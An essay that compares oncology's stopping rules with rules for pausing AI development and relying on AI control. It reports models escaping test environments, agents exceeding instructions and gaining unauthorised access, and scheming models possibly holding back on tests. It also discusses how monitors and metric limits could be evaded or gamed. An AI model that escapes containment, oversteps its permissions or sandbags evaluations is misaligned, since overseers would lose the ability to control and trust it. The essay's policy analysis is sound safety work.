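Oncologists stop or change a treatment when the cancer grows despite it, or when it does the patient more harm than good. Developers need a similar rule for AI control, because controls that work on one model may fail on the next. But a doctor who stops chemotherapy still has to treat the tumour, whereas developers can switch off a model or delay building its successor, and keep their controls on the models still running. Their rule is therefore mainly about when to stop using or developing AI.

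### How oncologists decide

Doctors in cancer trials judge tumour growth by a standard called RECIST (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours), and many doctors use something like it in ordinary care. They choose up to five tumours, measure the longest diameter of each on a scan and add the diameters together. The cancer counts as having progressed if the total is at least 20%, and at least 5 millimetres, above the smallest total recorded so far. A new tumour also counts as progression, even if the old ones are shrinking.

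Suppose treatment shrinks the total from 100 millimetres to 50, and a later scan finds 60. The patient has much less visible cancer than at the start, but the disease has progressed because the drug no longer controls it. The 20% margin stops doctors from abandoning a useful drug over a small measurement error.

A treatment's harm can also be a reason to stop it. In 2015, Holly Prigerson and colleagues reported in *JAMA Oncology* on 312 people whose metastatic cancer had progressed after at least one course of chemotherapy. Their doctors expected them to live six months or less, and about half were still having chemotherapy when they joined the study. After each patient died, the researchers asked a caregiver about the patient's last week. Among patients who had been fittest at the start, 56% of those on chemotherapy had a poor quality of life in that week, compared with 31% of the others.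 Among less fit patients, chemotherapy made no clear difference to quality of life. Chemotherapy was not associated with longer survival.

The patients had chosen their treatment with their doctors, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result raises doubts about the usual practice of offering late chemotherapy mainly to fitter patients, who tolerate it best but, in this study, also had the most to lose.

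### What would count as progression in AI

No AI company appears to have modelled its rules on RECIST, but parts of it would apply to AI control. Developers can stage attacks on their own controls and record how many get through. Suppose the controls miss 10% of staged attacks at first, 2% after improvements, and 4% when a newer model makes the attempts. The company could truthfully report that its controls are much better than at first, but their failure rate has doubled from its lowest point, which an oncologist would call progression. A new kind of misbehaviour could also count as progression, as a new tumour does.

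A clean test result would be less reassuring than a clean scan, though, because a scheming model might hold back. Doctors can reasonably continue a treatment until they see the tumor grow, but developers may need to stop unless they have good evidence that continuing is safe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moves in this direction by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and says it is hard to be as rigorous about AI because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

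The AI Futures Project doubts that this kind of rule can work yet. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder because it slows both safe and dangerous research. But a company that badly wants to continue will find it easier to write a persuasive safety case than to hide a large amount of computing power.

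### Catching an AI in the act

Redwood originally proposed that developers should shut an AI down if they catch it attempting serious harm, and keep it shut down until they have credible solutions. Control would then only have to work until the first catch. Redwood counted a catch as a success because it would make the misalignment clear and a shutdown much more likely.

This rule greatly affects how good the controls need to be. Suppose the controls catch 90% of attempts, and every attempt they miss is a catastrophe. If developers shut the AI down at the first catch, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, because the AI gets only one attempt. If they keep running the AI after each catch and it makes ten attempts, the chance with the same controls is about 65%.

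Greenblatt later revised the answer and now thinks control should focus on the period before developers have fairly clear evidence that an AI is consistently behaving very badly. He also thinks control researchers should prepare for companies that keep using a model despite strong evidence that it is scheming. The evidence from catching a model once may be ambiguous, and it may take several incidents to convince people who did not expect scheming.

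Oncologists sometimes wait for a second scan too. Immunotherapy can make a tumour look larger temporarily because immune cells move into it, so trials of these drugs often include a confirmatory scan four to eight weeks later. That delay is tolerable because few tumours do much damage in a month or two. In the example above, however, each further attempt that developers allow while gathering evidence adds another 10% chance of disaster.

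Shlegeris doubted in 2024 that even a blatant escape attempt would make a company stop work. He imagined sceptics inside the company arguing that models sometimes do strange things, perhaps imitating stories about AI, and that rivals would carry on. The company might then resume work after training the model not to repeat that particular behaviour. A company that won't stop needs controls that keep working against a model it already knows to be dangerous.

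### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI has paused frontier training more than once. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that it had done so and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, such as accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

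This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Shlegeris's doubts. A leading company accepted what it called "a real competitive cost", and its agents had done much damage in only one of these episodes, the Hugging Face incident.

But the September pause lasted 11 days. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI responded to a failure of control by improving its controls, as an oncologist might switch to a second drug when the first stops working. That is a reasonable way to fix a leaky test environment, but it falls well short of what Redwood had in mind, because better containment does not explain why the agents exceeded their instructions or make their successors less likely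 to do so.

The pauses are only a partial test of Redwood's rule, since nobody had shown that the models were scheming. They suggest that a company will stop for a week or two over a problem it knows how to fix, but nobody knows yet whether it would stop for years over one it could not fix.

Anthropic delayed training for a different reason. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met, and wanted to improve both, including the protection of the model's weights. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers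 from capabilities to safety.

Acting before an incident is better than waiting for one, especially if developers could not recover from the first serious incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. As worded, though, the promise doesn't specify what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. RECIST, by contrast, is useful partly because doctors agree on its threshold of 20% tumor growth before they see the scan, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that 25% is acceptable.

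### Why a pause by one company gains so little

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay stops a training run, but in the project's model, researchers keep finding better algorithms and methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use them. The company mostly loses the help that the new AI model would have given its researchers if it had arrived sooner.

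Two or three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks, so by this estimate research would run at 93% to 95% of its usual pace during the delay.

A waiting period before a company uses each new model for AI research has a larger effect, because it applies to every new model and directly delays that model's help with the research. Lifland's estimates assume that companies apply the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

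| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Even these delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly worse. The statistician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted. He had compared the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the wait to slowing to 85 km/h. He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude once AI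 starts improving itself, which he considers optimistic. The six waits would total 84 days.

A complete halt, including research, would gain more time, but rivals limit how much. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops, the next one reaches the same point three months later and the frontier starts moving again. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a halt by one US company could delay the frontier by a few months at most, and a halt by all of them could delay it by up to a year, or longer if Chinese developers slowed down too.

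*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, makes the same point about incentives, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to his staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement may be hard to reach.

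### The case for capability restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, starts from the point that safety research takes time. If people don't have enough time at each stage of AI development to make the next stage safe, they fail. Using AIs to do the research helps a great deal, but how long the AIs have still matters. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only by slowing down. Carlsmith says their position then amounts to planning to die in those scenarios.

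His firmest conclusion is that people should have the option of slowing down, which he calls "building the brakes". A government can support this without having decided to slow down. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use the brakes quite a lot, even though that would delay the benefits of AI. The difficult questions are whether restraint is feasible and whether it would do more good than harm.

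Frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments can control. Better algorithms are much harder to restrict, and they make any computing power that escapes the restrictions more useful. Suppose that an international halt misses 1% of the world's AI computing power, and that secret research makes each chip three times as productive every year. After about 4.2 years, the hidden 1% could do as much as all the world's AI chips could when the halt began. If productivity rose tenfold a year, this would take only two years. A halt, like a set of controls, may therefore work for only a limited time.

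Carlsmith also separates stopping all progress from deciding when it may resume. An international body that approved new models would have to examine them, which could mean sharing valuable secrets between countries that don't trust each other. A simple halt avoids this at first, but if the halt can't last, governments will soon need a way to decide what is safe.

Restraint could also backfire. Carlsmith worries most that it would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. A badly run attempt might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Unused progress could also build up during a halt, so that capabilities jump when it ends. If companies stopped for a year and then quickly made up nine months of the lost progress, the halt would still have gained three months, but the new models might arrive faster than anyone could test controls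 on them. Carlsmith still thinks people should make a serious effort at restraint.

Amodei agrees that companies must slow down but calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. That fallback is fairly close to Amodei's policy. They disagree mainly about whether to try for a pause and a deal first, largely because Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead.

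Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Does restraint compete with control?

Control and pausing can interfere with each other. A company that trusts its controls has less reason to pause, and a pause can delay safety work along with everything else. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, so a long pause on the same terms would also have delayed tests of its most capable models.

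Mostly, though, restraint makes control more useful. If capability grows half as fast, the same controls last twice as long. Smaller steps between models also help, because developers can test their controls at each step.

A halt would also leave many capable models in use, and developers would still need to control any they could not trust. Those models could do safety research during the halt. It would be better to gain time through restraint and use control to make the AIs' help safer than to rely on control for both. A government might also find it easier to sustain a halt if people could keep benefiting from existing models.

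Restraint also depends on control because someone has to notice the evidence that justifies stopping, and much of that evidence will come from monitoring. If companies monitored less because they expected to stop in time, they might never learn that they should have stopped.

### Agreed limits and how to measure them

OpenAI has proposed shared limits so that no company would have to slow down alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in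 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The idea builds on one that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward a week earlier. He suggested that companies stay below a limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. This is the nearest thing in AI to a medical stopping rule, because companies would agree on the measurement and the condition for continuing before anyone reached the limit.

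OpenAI favours measuring models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the related measure of pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit when used alone. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his three objections. The first is that pretraining loss misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3.

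Companies could also make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make the models under it more dangerous. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to control because it directly affects whether the controls will work.

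*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), by the LessWrong user Davidmanheim, describes a further difficulty in comparing companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more of them. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit there would stop the second company but not the first, although their models are equally good. Measuring loss per character of the same text would remove this particular distortion.

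Larsen, Lifland and Westover share several of these concerns in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also think current models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training, without better pretraining.

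They still support the proposal as it stands, because even a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it later. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging whether companies comply, and OpenAI has not said who that would be.
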